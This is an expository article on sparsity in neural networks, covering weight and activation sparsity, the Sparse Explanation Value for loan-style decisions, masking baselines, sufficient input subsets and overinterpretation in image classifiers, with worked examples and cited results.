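# Sparse concepts and sparse decisions in neural networks without sparse weights or activations

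## What can be sparse in a neural network

A neural network is a model that turns a list of numbers into a prediction through many simple calculations arranged in layers. A list of numbers is sparse when most of its entries are zero. Engineers usually apply the word to the numbers a network stores, called weights, or to the numbers it computes along the way, called activations. But even when few of these are zero, a prediction can still depend on only one or two of the network's inputs, and a separate body of research tries to define and measure this kind of sparsity.

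### Weights, activations and input features

The numbers that go into a network are its input features. For a loan application, they might be income, age and length of credit history; for an image, the brightness of each pixel. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the unit's activation. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the sum for a whole layer as Wx + b, where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights and b the list of biases. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

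Without the activation function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The L0 count is the number of non-zero entries in a list. For (4, 0, 0, −2, 0), it is 2. An entry of 0.001 counts as much as an entry of 1,000. Real networks produce many tiny numbers and few exact zeros, so researchers often pick a threshold and treat any entry with a smaller magnitude as zero. The count then depends partly on the threshold.

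People can attend to only a few things at once, so they hope that sparse things will be easier to understand. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that a person can handle seven items at a time, give or take two. That estimate supports short explanations more directly than it supports sparse networks, because a network with a billion weights still has ten million nonzero weights when 99% of them are zero.

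### Four objects that may be sparse

Weight sparsity means that most of a network's parameters are exactly zero. It is used mainly for efficiency, since software can store only the nonzero weights and their positions and skip multiplications by zero.

Activation sparsity means that most internal units are zero, or near zero, on any given input. It is also used mainly for efficiency, because the next layer can skip computations involving units that are zero.

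Some networks develop sparse activations without being trained to. Li, You and colleagues examined transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with ReLU units in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2023). On average, only 3.0% of the activations they measured were non-zero in the language model T5-Base, and only 6.3% in the image model ViT-B/16. The figure is about 50% at the start of training, because random weights give positive and negative sums about equally often and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. By the end of one T5 run, the average had fallen to 2.7%, with individual layers between 1.1% and 12.0%. Dead units, which never activate, do not explain the drop. Every unit in the first layer of a trained T5 was active on some input, but 93.5% were active less than a tenth of the time.

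To find the cause of the sparsity, Li and colleagues trained the image model on random labels, then on random pixels, then on an endless supply of new random pairs. The activations stayed sparse each time, and even with random labels fewer than 10% of the units in any layer were active. The researchers suspect that the training process itself causes the sparsity, and they show for a simplified network that the first training steps push activations down. Random labels give a network no meaningful categories to learn, so sparse activations alone are weak evidence that a network has sorted its inputs into concepts.

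Most current language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, which yield small numbers where ReLU would yield zeros. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how many activations such a model can do without. They kept the largest activations until these made up a chosen share of the total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. If the activations are 8, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a share of 90% keeps only the first two. The highest sparsity at which a model retained 99% of its performance tended to rise with model size across the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Szatkowski and colleagues put the speed-up from such methods at roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times, which is a modest practical gain.

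A few researchers do use zeros in activations to recover meaning. Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama (2023) observe in *SPARLING* that the values inside a network generally do not correspond to meaningful concepts, so they force one layer to be extremely sparse to make its values meaningful. In one task, the network receives a noisy image of digits in a circle and must output the digits in order. Only about 4.5 in every 100,000 entries of the ideal middle layer are non-zero, one for each digit present. On synthetic tasks of this kind, the network located the hidden items with over 90% accuracy after training only on the final answers. Their guarantee assumes that the true concepts are rare, confined to small patches of the input, and both necessary and sufficient for the answer.

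A single prediction has decision sparsity when a few input features account for it, whatever the size of the model. Sun and colleagues contrast this with global sparsity, where the model as a whole uses few components, such as non-zero coefficients or the leaves of a decision tree. A bank's model may use fifty features and still reject one applicant only for having no credit history. It may reject another applicant because of a different feature, so the model needs all fifty even if each decision depends on only one.

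Concept sparsity means that a few concepts, usually groups of input features that act together, are enough to reproduce all of a model's outputs on an input and on versions of it with some features missing.

Researchers have often expected sparse weights to make networks simpler in other ways, but the results are mixed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports roughly 16-fold smaller circuits in language models trained with sparse weights. A circuit is a part of a network that is sufficient to perform a given task. Pruning, which removes weights from an ordinary trained network, has simplified networks less. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) found that pruning an image classifier did not change the number of units that recognise a human-identifiable concept until it removed enough weights to reduce accuracy. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) found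 that the circuits behind a pruned image model's decisions had no fewer units than those of the original model.

### A dense network that uses one input

A very small network is enough to separate the four objects. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units, which sit between input and output:

h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = x1 − x2

output = (h1 + h2) / 2

The six weights are 1, 1, 1, −1, ½ and ½, and none is zero. For x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the hidden units take the values 4 and 2, and the output is 3. If x2 changes to −5, the hidden units change to −2 and 8, but the output is still 3. The x2 terms cancel, so the output always equals x1. A hidden unit is zero only when x1 = x2 or x1 = −x2.

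| Object | Entries in the list | Non-zero entries at x1 = 3, x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 | 6 |
| Activations of hidden units | 2 | 2 |
| Input features that affect the output | 2 | 1 |
| Groups of inputs with an effect of their own (x1, x2, the pair) | 3 | 1 |

The cancellation is perfect because the network is linear. With ReLU on both hidden units, the activations at x1 = 3 and x2 = 1 are still 4 and 2 and the output is still 3, but the number of groups with an effect rises from one to three. Setting x2 to zero gives an output of 3. Setting x1 to zero makes the second sum negative, which ReLU changes to zero, so the output is 0.5 instead of the linear network's 0. These separate effects add up to 3.5, so the pair must contribute −0.5 to bring the output to 3. All three groups also have an effect at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, even though the second unit then outputs zero and the activations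 are sparser than in the linear network. Cho makes the related point in *Three faces of sparsity* that a list with few non-zero entries can become dense after passing through a non-linear layer, so a sparse code does not guarantee a sparse computation.

### Masking and baseline values

In a network with billions of weights, nobody can work out such cancellations by hand, so researchers change the input and observe the output. Masking means replacing chosen input variables with stand-in values so that they count as absent. The stand-ins are necessary because the network's formula needs a number for every input variable. Papers on interactions call these values baselines, and papers on decision sparsity call them references.

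A masked input has the original value for every variable in a chosen set S and the baseline value for every other variable. An input with n variables has 2ⁿ possible masks, which is 1,024 for ten variables and more than a million for twenty.

In the linear network above, with x1 = 3, x2 = 1 and a baseline of zero, masking x2 leaves the output at 3 and masking x1 reduces it to 0, so the test correctly picks out x1. If the baseline for x1 is instead 3, perhaps because 3 is the average value in the data, masking x1 changes nothing, and neither input appears to matter even though the network is the same.

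In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features. Some replace the features with zeros or other default values, some average the output over many plausible values, and some train a separate model for each subset of features. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes methods whose default is a gray pixel for images or a feature's mean for other data. Covert and colleagues argue that the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability is to average over the values that the missing features tend to take given the features that remain. Unlike using a fixed default, this requires knowing how the features vary together.

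According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), the choice of a fixed baseline heavily influences how much credit each feature receives, and the criteria for choosing one can be unclear. Masking can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. For example, a photograph with half its pixels gray may push a classifier towards some class for reasons unrelated to the missing content. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls this distortion missingness bias and measures it by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes shift when features are missing.

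How much the choice of reference matters depends on the claim. Sun and colleagues use a population mean or median because they want to explain a decision by comparison with a typical case, so the dependence on a reference is part of their question. This dependence is more of a problem for claims about the concepts inside a network. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the sparsity they measure depends on the baseline as well as on the network, and that the best baseline is an open problem. They start from each variable's mean and adjust it within a narrow range to make the result sparser, so a low count reflects both the network and a baseline chosen to favour sparsity.

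### Three meanings of "concept"

The word "concept" is as ambiguous as "sparse". *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that the definition of "concept" varies across the literature. At least three uses matter here.

In its most familiar sense, a concept is a human idea with a label, such as "wheel" or "fluffy ear". *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) formalises a concept as a function that gives each input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). People can supply the labels in advance, as in a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a fixed list of concepts and then bases its answer on those predictions. The list limits what the model can use, and accuracy suffers if the list omits something relevant.

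Other researchers look for concepts as directions in activation space, where each unit's activation is one coordinate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying hypothesis that a network's activations are roughly a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the strength of one concept on the current input. The small linear network fits this description exactly, since its activations (h1, h2) equal x1 times (1, 1) plus x2 times (1, −1). Inputs of 3 and 1 give (4, 2). Both units mix the two inputs, but the component along (1, 1) depends only on x1. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that no human word describes. They use "feature" for the structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept, whereas in work on decision sparsity a feature is an input, such as income.

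Ren and colleagues define a concept as a group of inputs that act together, which they note differs from earlier usage. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly push the output towards the meaning "calm down", and masking any one of them removes that effect. Such groups are easy to define and count, but the definition does not require that a person would recognise them as ideas.

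### What the main methods count

The Sparse Explanation Value is the smallest number of features that must switch between an input and a reference to flip a prediction. Research on interactions counts the groups of inputs whose joint effect on the output is large enough to matter. Both counts need only the network's outputs on altered inputs, so they can be applied to dense networks without changing them. Sparse autoencoders need access to the activations, which they rewrite as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, and the count is the number of directions used for a given input. Weight-sparse training requires a new network, and the counts are the number of non-zero weights and the number of parts in a circuit.

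## Counting the features that decide a prediction

Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) argue in *Improving Decision Sparsity* that a rejected loan applicant does not care about variables that contributed nothing to the decision. The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), which Sun and colleagues introduced, counts only the features needed to flip the prediction. A lower SEV means a sparser decision, and the minimum, 1, means that a single feature is enough to flip it.

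### Mixing a query with a reference

SEV applies to models that choose between two outcomes. The "positive" outcome is the one that needs explaining, such as a loan rejection. The query is the input that received that outcome. The reference is a comparison case that receives the negative outcome, such as an imaginary applicant with the median value of every feature.

Between the two lie the query's 2ᵖ masked versions, or mixtures, where p is the number of features. They form the corners of a cube with p dimensions, or hypercube, and moving along one edge of the cube switches one feature. In symbols, a list b contains a 1 for each feature with the query's value and a 0 for each feature with the reference's value, and the mixture is

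x(b) = b ⊙ x + (1 − b) ⊙ r

where x is the query, r is the reference and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If f gives 1 for the positive outcome and 0 for the negative one, and ‖·‖₀ is the L0 count, the two main versions of SEV are

SEV+ = the smallest ‖b‖₀ for which f(x(b)) = 1

SEV− = the smallest ‖1 − b‖₀ for which f(x(b)) = 0

SEV+ starts at the reference and is the smallest number of the applicant's values that would get an otherwise typical person rejected. SEV− starts at the query and is the smallest number that must change to typical values before the model approves the loan.

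A restricted version rules out some moves to reflect real-world constraints. For example, a bank might forbid explanations that involve the applicant's age. Restrictions can raise the count or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, because they leave fewer corners to search. Some queries may have no permitted explanation.

### A loan application with three features

Sun and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a loan application that has three features, an SEV+ of 1 and an SEV− of 2. A simple scoring model reproduces those counts. Suppose the features are credit history, loan size and housing, and the model rejects any application that scores above zero. The reference scores −1.5. Replacing its typical credit history with the applicant's adds 2, and replacing its loan size or housing with the applicant's adds 1 each.

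| Values taken from the applicant | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | −1.5 | Approved |
| Credit history | 0.5 | Rejected |
| Loan size | −0.5 | Approved |
| Housing | −0.5 | Approved |
| Credit history, loan size | 1.5 | Rejected |
| Credit history, housing | 1.5 | Rejected |
| Loan size, housing | 0.5 | Rejected |
| All three (the query) | 2.5 | Rejected |

Giving a typical person the applicant's credit history is enough to get them rejected, so SEV+ is 1. Changing any one of the applicant's three values to a typical one still leads to rejection. Changing both credit history and loan size lowers the score to −0.5, which reverses the decision, so SEV− is 2. Changing credit history and housing works equally well. The count is unique, but the explanation need not be, so a bank that reports only one of the two pairs is itself choosing which explanation to give.

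The sum of SEV+ and SEV− is at most p + 1. If SEV+ is k, every mixture with fewer than k of the query's values receives the negative outcome. Changing p − k + 1 of the query's features leaves only k − 1 of its values, so it always flips the prediction. SEV− is therefore at most p − k + 1. In a model with many features, one count can still be small and the other very large.

SEV+ also leaves out whatever counts in the applicant's favour. Suppose another applicant starts from the same reference score of −1.5. Credit history adds 2, loan size adds 3, and large savings subtract 2, so the total is 1.5 and the model rejects the loan. SEV+ is 1, because the credit history alone would give a typical person a score of 0.5 and get them rejected. But if this applicant asked for a loan of typical size, the score would be −1.5 and the model would approve it despite the poor credit history. "Rejected because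 of credit history" is a correct SEV+ explanation, but it leaves out this applicant's savings. SEV− keeps the savings in place, so it is closer to what most applicants mean when they ask why they were rejected.

The search for an SEV can start with single features, then try pairs, then groups of three, and stop when the prediction first flips. For a model with 23 features, 10,902 of the more than eight million possible mixtures have one to four switches. The search is unnecessary in a linear model because each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, so one can sort the amounts and switch the largest first. In other models, the computation needed for an exact answer grows quickly when no small set of features flips the prediction, so SEV is easiest to compute where decisions are sparse.

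### Results on six tables of data

Sun and colleagues tested the measure on six datasets. German Credit and FICO cover credit risk, Adult covers income, COMPAS covers whether defendants reoffend, and Diabetes and MIMIC contain hospital records.

German Credit is the clearest case of sparse decisions from dense models. The dense models had an average SEV+ between 1.00 and 1.10, and an average SEV− between 1.58 and 1.74. So for nearly every person with a positive prediction, giving a typical person just one of their values was enough to produce the same prediction, and changing one or two of their own values was usually enough to reverse theirs. The slides for *Improving Decision Sparsity* show a dense credit model, a long linear formula with weights such as 0.33 for the credit amount, 0.21 for the duration, −0.07 for having a telephone and −0.01 for the years at the present address. Almost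 every variable has some weight, but most of the weights are too small to change a decision.

On the Adult dataset, Sun and colleagues compared decision sparsity with model sparsity. A regression with 88% of its coefficients at zero had an average SEV+ of 1.95, compared with 2.30 for a regression with almost no zero coefficients. Removing most of the coefficients lowered the average by about a third of a feature per decision. A model trained for low SEV reached 1.00 without any zero coefficients, although another table in the same paper gives 1.10. By either figure, training for low SEV reduced the average far more than removing coefficients did.

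The counts were higher on other datasets. On FICO, Sun and colleagues describe the average SEV− as about 4, but their detailed tables give values from 2.46 to 3.58. On MIMIC, SEV+ ranged from 4.27 to 5.26. Four or five features still fit within Miller's limit of about seven items, but these decisions depend on more than one feature. SEV varies too much between datasets for low values to be a general property of dense models. It depends on the data, the model and the reference.

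### SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations

On COMPAS, Sun and colleagues compared SEV explanations with those of three widely used methods, SHAP, LIME and DiCE.

SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features. In the first loan example, it would give 2 to credit history and 1 each to loan size and housing, which add up to the difference of 4 between the applicant's score and the reference's. This ranks the features correctly but does not show how many of them decide the outcome. Credit history has the largest share, yet changing it alone still leaves the applicant rejected. LIME fits a small linear model to the original model's predictions on inputs near the query and reports the linear model's weights. If the linear model fits badly, its weights explain the prediction poorly. SEV checks each claimed flip on the original model, which is why Sun and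 colleagues call its explanations completely faithful.

DiCE is closer to SEV−. It produces counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an input that receive a different prediction, and it looks for several that differ from one another. Counting the changes is standard practice in this field. *FCx* (2026), which describes a method for finding feasible counterfactuals, defines sparsity as

S(x, x′) = the number of features p for which xₚ ≠ x′ₚ

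where x′ is the altered input. An SEV− explanation is a counterfactual too, but its new values must come from the reference. An unrestricted search can choose any value, so the smallest counterfactual never has more changes than SEV−, and often has fewer. The rejected applicant with an SEV− of 2 could get approval by changing only the loan size, if the new loan were far smaller than the typical one and lowered the score by more than 2.5. One extreme change is sparser than two ordinary ones, but it may be less useful and less realistic. SEV gives up some sparsity in return for a comparison with a case that people recognise.

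Methods that do not search for the smallest change can produce very long explanations. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) studies recourse, or advice on what a person could change to get a better decision, when the bank may later update its model. On German Credit and a dataset of small-business loans, the researchers varied a parameter λ and counted the features each method changed. At very small values of λ, the existing method ROAR appeared to change every feature. The paper's own algorithms added one or two changes on German Credit and none on the small-business data. All of these methods explained logistic regressions on the same data, so the difference in length came from the methods, not the decisions. A long counterfactual is therefore poor evidence that a decision is dense, but a minimum such as SEV− can support that conclusion, at least for a given reference.

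### Training a model to make sparse decisions

Sun and colleagues also add a penalty for high SEV to the usual training objective, which rewards accurate predictions. Because SEV is a whole number, ordinary training cannot reduce it in small steps, so they calculate the penalty from the model's predicted probabilities.

The All-Opt+ penalty looks at the p mixtures that are one step from the reference. For each training example with a positive prediction, it takes the mixture with the highest probability of the positive outcome. If that probability is below 0.5, no single feature is enough, and the penalty pushes it up. Apart from a constant, the penalty for one example is

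max(0, 0.5 − the highest probability one step from the reference)

All-Opt− does the same from the other end. It takes the p mixtures one step from the query, finds the one with the lowest probability, and pushes it down towards 0.5:

max(0, the lowest probability one step from the query − 0.5)

In the first loan example, suppose a logistic function turns the scores into probabilities. A typical person given the applicant's credit history scores 0.5, a probability of 0.62, so the All-Opt+ penalty is zero. The best single change to the query, giving it a typical credit history, also leaves a score of 0.5. The All-Opt− penalty is therefore 0.12, and training would continue to adjust the weights until one change is enough. Both penalties are designed to produce an SEV of 1. Reducing a count from five to four lowers them only if it also moves a one-step mixture towards the boundary. This may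 make the method less suitable for problems that depend on many features.

Sun and colleagues state that their algorithms reduce SEV without sacrificing accuracy. Their results support this for some combinations of model and data, but not all.

| Dataset and setting | Accuracy before | Accuracy with low-SEV training |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, restricted SEV | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| FICO, neural network | 0.72 | 0.67 |
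| Diabetes, linear model | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The drop in accuracy on COMPAS means three more errors for every hundred people. On Diabetes it means six more, and that model started only 12 percentage points above chance on a balanced two-way choice. For decisions about credit or medical care, such losses may outweigh the benefit of a shorter explanation. Low SEV often involves no loss of accuracy but sometimes involves a large one, so a user has to check.

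### Moving the reference towards the boundary

A model can also have a low SEV+ for reasons that have little to do with simpler decisions. If the reference is barely on the negative side, almost any single unfavourable value will make its prediction positive, so SEV+ will be 1 for nearly everyone.

The second training method, Vol-Opt, makes this possibility easy to see, because it concerns the volume of the region where SEV+ is above 1. Take a linear model in which every value of the query counts against the applicant, and let t be the distance of the reference's score below zero. SEV+ is above 1 when no single feature adds more than t but all of them together do. If we measure each feature by what it adds to the score, the first condition describes a cube with sides of length t and a volume of tᵖ. The second condition removes the corner of the cube where the total stays below t, which has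 a volume of tᵖ/p!. Converting back to the original units of the features means dividing by the sizes of the weights:

volume = (1 − 1/p!) × (t/|w₁|) × … × (t/|wₚ|)

Each factor t/|wⱼ| is the distance that feature j alone must move from its reference value to flip the prediction. The volume can be small only if some of these distances are small, which means the reference is close to the decision boundary. With three features, reducing t from 1.5 to 0.5 without changing the weights makes the region 27 times smaller. The model still has the same number of weights and combines the features in the same proportions, but it now rejects people for smaller departures from the reference.

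In the loan example, the applicant's three values still add 2, 1 and 1, and only the constant in the model's formula changes.

| Score of the reference | Score of the applicant | SEV+ | SEV− |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 3 |
| −1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| −2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| −3.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

As the reference approaches the boundary, SEV+ falls and SEV− rises. When the reference is at −0.5, giving a typical person any one of the applicant's three values is enough to get that person rejected, but the applicant would have to change all three to be approved.

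The same pattern appears in real data. *Improving Decision Sparsity* reports that moving the FICO reference nearer to the boundary raised the average SEV−, the number of features that "decided" a case, from 2.76 to 4.95, even though the people and their data stayed the same.

The accuracy term in the training objective limits how far a model can exploit this, since a model that rejects too many people makes more errors. Sun and colleagues also penalise a model whose reference crosses to the positive side. This penalty keeps the definitions valid but does not keep the reference far from the boundary. A reference with a 45% probability of rejection is still on the negative side, and one mildly unfavourable value could move it to the positive side.

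A low SEV+ is therefore more convincing when SEV− is also low. Both are low on German Credit, with averages below 1.11 and 1.75. The value of 1.00 on Adult is harder to interpret because it is an SEV+ from a model trained to minimise SEV+. To judge it, a reader would need to know the model's SEV− and its probability for the reference.

### Choosing a reference for each person

The average person may also be a poor reference to use for everyone. A 22-year-old with a short credit history differs from the median applicant in many ways that have nothing to do with the loan. Replacing the length of their credit history with the median might produce a 22-year-old with fifteen years of credit, which is impossible.

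*Improving Decision Sparsity* calls an explanation credible when the altered input resembles real people who received the negative outcome. It fits a statistical model to the data to estimate how likely the altered input is. The impossible 22-year-old would get a very low likelihood, although SEV alone would rate the explanation as ideal because changing only one feature flips the prediction.

Cluster-based SEV addresses the problem by using several references instead of one. It sorts the people with negative predictions into groups of similar cases and compares each query with the centre of a nearby group. A young applicant's reference might then be a typical young applicant who got a loan. The two have fewer irrelevant differences, and mixtures of them are more likely to resemble real people. But nearby references also tend to be closer to the decision boundary, so making explanations more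 credible can also make them less sparse by raising SEV−, as happened on FICO.

The researchers recover some of the sparsity by allowing flexible references, whose values may move slightly from the centre of the group. If a typical income of 40,000 is not quite enough to flip a prediction, 42,000 may be, and the explanation then needs one feature instead of two. If the permitted range is very wide, the method becomes an unrestricted search for counterfactuals and no longer makes a comparison with a typical case.

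A decision tree tests features in sequence until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Tree-based SEV can use any leaf with a negative prediction as a reference, so it avoids choosing a centre. The count is the smallest number of features that must change for the query to reach one of these leaves. Suppose approval is the negative prediction, and a tree first checks whether a loan applicant has a credit history and approves those who do. It approves the others only if the loan is 10,000 or less. An applicant with no credit history who requests 12,000 is rejected, but changing either the credit history or the loan amount would lead to approval, so the count is 1.

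A query has a tree-based SEV of 1 whenever the other answer to some question on its route leads directly to a negative leaf, because changing that answer is enough and the earlier answers can stay as they are. Many small trees meet this condition for most of their positive leaves. The TOpt algorithm makes use of this by searching many almost equally accurate trees and selecting the one with the lowest SEV. Since every candidate is already accurate, the search does not trade accuracy for sparsity in the way a penalty can. The method works only for models small enough to permit such a search, and a small tree is already sparse as a whole, so TOpt adds less than All-Opt to the case for sparse decisions in dense models.

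*Improving Decision Sparsity* also adapts All-Opt− to the new references and reports that retraining models this way reduced accuracy only slightly, a better result than some in the first paper. It compares its explanations with those of existing counterfactual methods on sparsity and credibility. Some credibility figures repeat exactly across rows, which suggests a copying error, so the credibility ranking may be unreliable.

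### Dependence on the reference and causal links

Even with better references, the count still depends on which reference is used, and the researchers state in their slides that SEV− is sensitive to the reference. They respond by making the reference more meaningful, which suits an explanation of one person's decision but does not settle how to compare models. If an analyst tries several references and reports the lowest average, the result reflects the references as much as the model. To compare two models fairly, the analyst needs to fix a rule for choosing references beforehand.

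SEV also does not account for causal links between features. It switches features independently, but changing one often changes others. A larger income may come with a new job, which shortens the applicant's time with their present employer and may make the model's prediction less favorable. *Improving Decision Sparsity* acknowledges this limit. The credibility test helps partly, because combinations that violate a strong link are rare in the data and get a low likelihood. But it cannot show which feature causes which, and a combination may be common in the data even if no action would produce it for a given person. SEV can therefore correctly identify which features change the model's prediction and still be a poor guide to action.

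Recent research on counterfactuals has run into the same problem when counting changes. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) measures how well a set of changes respects the dependencies between features. Penalizing the number of changes shortened explanations but did not reliably make them more coherent. Building the dependencies into the penalty made explanations both shorter and more coherent, at least on data with a clear dependency structure. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicted a 43% chance that a person in an insurance dataset would buy a policy, just below the threshold. A short, coherent explanation shows that a few related factors decide such a borderline case, and the same analysis can flag decisions that depend on a single sensitive attribute.

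A strict limit on the number of changes can make advice for whole groups less effective. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) presents SOGAR, a method that gives each group of people one shared set of changes. Lowering the maximum from three changes to two raised the loss, which measures how badly the advice fails, from 0.17 to 0.44 on Adult and from 0.07 to 0.17 on a dataset about employee attrition, because two changes could not cover everything that the harder groups needed. These figures do not contradict the low SEV values on Adult, because a shared set of changes must work for a whole group, and the deciding feature can differ from one member to the next.

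## Sparse decisions in image and text networks

A short list of columns from a credit table can serve as an explanation because the columns have names. An image classifier receives pixels, which individually mean nothing to a person. Researchers have still tried to find out how few pixels or words, or how few of a network's internal features, are enough to determine a prediction. They study much the same question as work on decision sparsity, but their papers use the terms "sufficient subsets", "sparse decision layers" and "effective concepts" instead.

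### Small subsets that keep a decision

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps a model's decision when everything else is masked. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in the decision, τ a chosen threshold, and x_S the input with every feature outside the set S replaced by its average value. S is sufficient if

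f(x_S) ≥ τ

and minimal if no smaller part of S also reaches τ. When τ is the model's ordinary decision threshold and the averages serve as the reference, the smallest sufficient subset has exactly as many features as SEV+.

Nobody can test every subset of a long text or an image, so Carter and colleagues search backwards:

1. Start with the whole input. Try masking each remaining feature, and mask for good the one whose loss lowers the confidence least. Repeat until nothing is left.
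2. Restore the features in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ. The restored features are a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset and search the remaining features for another. Stop when they no longer reach τ together.

In the first loan example, the search masks credit history last, and restoring it alone brings the score to 0.5, which is enough for a rejection. With credit history masked, loan size and housing together also give 0.5, so they form another sufficient subset. SEV− is 2 because the bank has two separate grounds for rejecting this applicant.

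For an image of 1,024 pixels, one backward pass takes about 525,000 evaluations of the model. It produces a subset from which no single feature can be dropped, though a smaller subset of different features may still exist.

Carter and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicts a beer's aroma rating from a written review. For strongly positive predictions, the median subset contained 3.9% of the text and the largest 17.3%. When they ranked the words with LIME instead and added them until the prediction held, the median rose to 7.2% and the maximum to 84%. Many subsets made sense, such as "creme brulee brulee" or "grapefruit mango pineapple". Others did not match what people would choose. In one review, the prediction fell from 0.93 to 0.62 when the network received only the sentences that readers had marked as describing the aroma.

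A second network with similar accuracy often needed only "delicious" or "very nice", which praise the beer without mentioning its smell. Subsets of words that were enough for one network were typically not enough for the other, so these subsets reflect the network at least as much as the review.

### Confident decisions from unrecognisable pixels

With images, the subsets can make no sense at all. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They used backward selection to keep 5% of the pixels in each image, about 51 of 1,024, and set the rest to zero. The table gives the results for one type of network, ResNet18. Random guessing would score 10%.

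| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.17% |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.76% |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.08% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.96% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.27% |

The network trained on full images was, on average, slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the whole picture. Four people then tried to classify 100 of the reduced images, all taken from photographs the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. The people were right 19.2% of the time, compared with roughly 94% for people who see full CIFAR-10 images.

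On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.14% of the image to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels clustered along the borders. They traced the plate and table in a photograph of a pizza, and lay in the sky in one of a traffic light. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing a person would recognise as evidence. Decisions like these are very sparse by the measures of the previous section, but may not make sense to a person.

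Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels carry real statistical patterns in the benchmark, because networks trained on those pixels alone did as well as networks trained on full images. But the pixels were selected because they best supported the original network's prediction, so the selection itself may reveal the answer. This objection does not affect the simpler finding that a network trained on ordinary photographs stays confident when 95% of the picture is removed.

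It is harder to establish whether the network relies on those pixels when it is given the whole photograph. One ResNet18 classified the selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another copy trained from a different random start reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. A faster search, which masks pixels in batches, found different subsets in the same dataset, mostly near the edges. One photograph can evidently contain many sufficient subsets, and a search returns the first one it finds.

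Images that the networks misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets, even though the networks were less confident about these images than about those they classified correctly. Averaging the outputs of several networks enlarged the subsets and raised accuracy. Randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels in training and testing also enlarged the subsets. For ResNet18, this lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised it on blurred and otherwise corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%.

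### Training a network to give a short reason

The size of a sufficient subset also depends on what happens to the other features. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three standards of sufficiency. A baseline sufficient reason keeps the prediction the same when the other features take fixed values. A probabilistic one does so with high probability when they take random values. A robust one does so for all values within a given distance of the originals.

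Instead of searching after training, Bassan and colleagues train a network to produce a subset along with each prediction. An extra output gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. The network then processes the input again with the other features altered. Training minimises

L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

where L_pred penalises wrong predictions, L_faith penalises a changed prediction on the altered input, and L_card is the sum of the scores, which pushes the subset to shrink. The constants λ and ξ set the balance.

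They trained one network for each standard on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Standard | Other pixels | Average subset | Subset keeps the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Zero | 23.69% of pixels | 96.52% of images |
| Probabilistic | Random | 0.65% | 99.11% |
| Robust | Within 0.12 of the original | 1.42% | 99.28% |

The figures come from three different networks, so they reflect the training as well as the standard. Even so, a claim that "1% of the pixels suffice" is hard to interpret without knowing how the other 99% were changed. Under the robust standard they barely change, so the rest of the digit stays visible. Subsets found by Anchors, an older method, passed the robust test on 97.5% of digits but kept the prediction on only 16.1% when the other pixels were set to zero.

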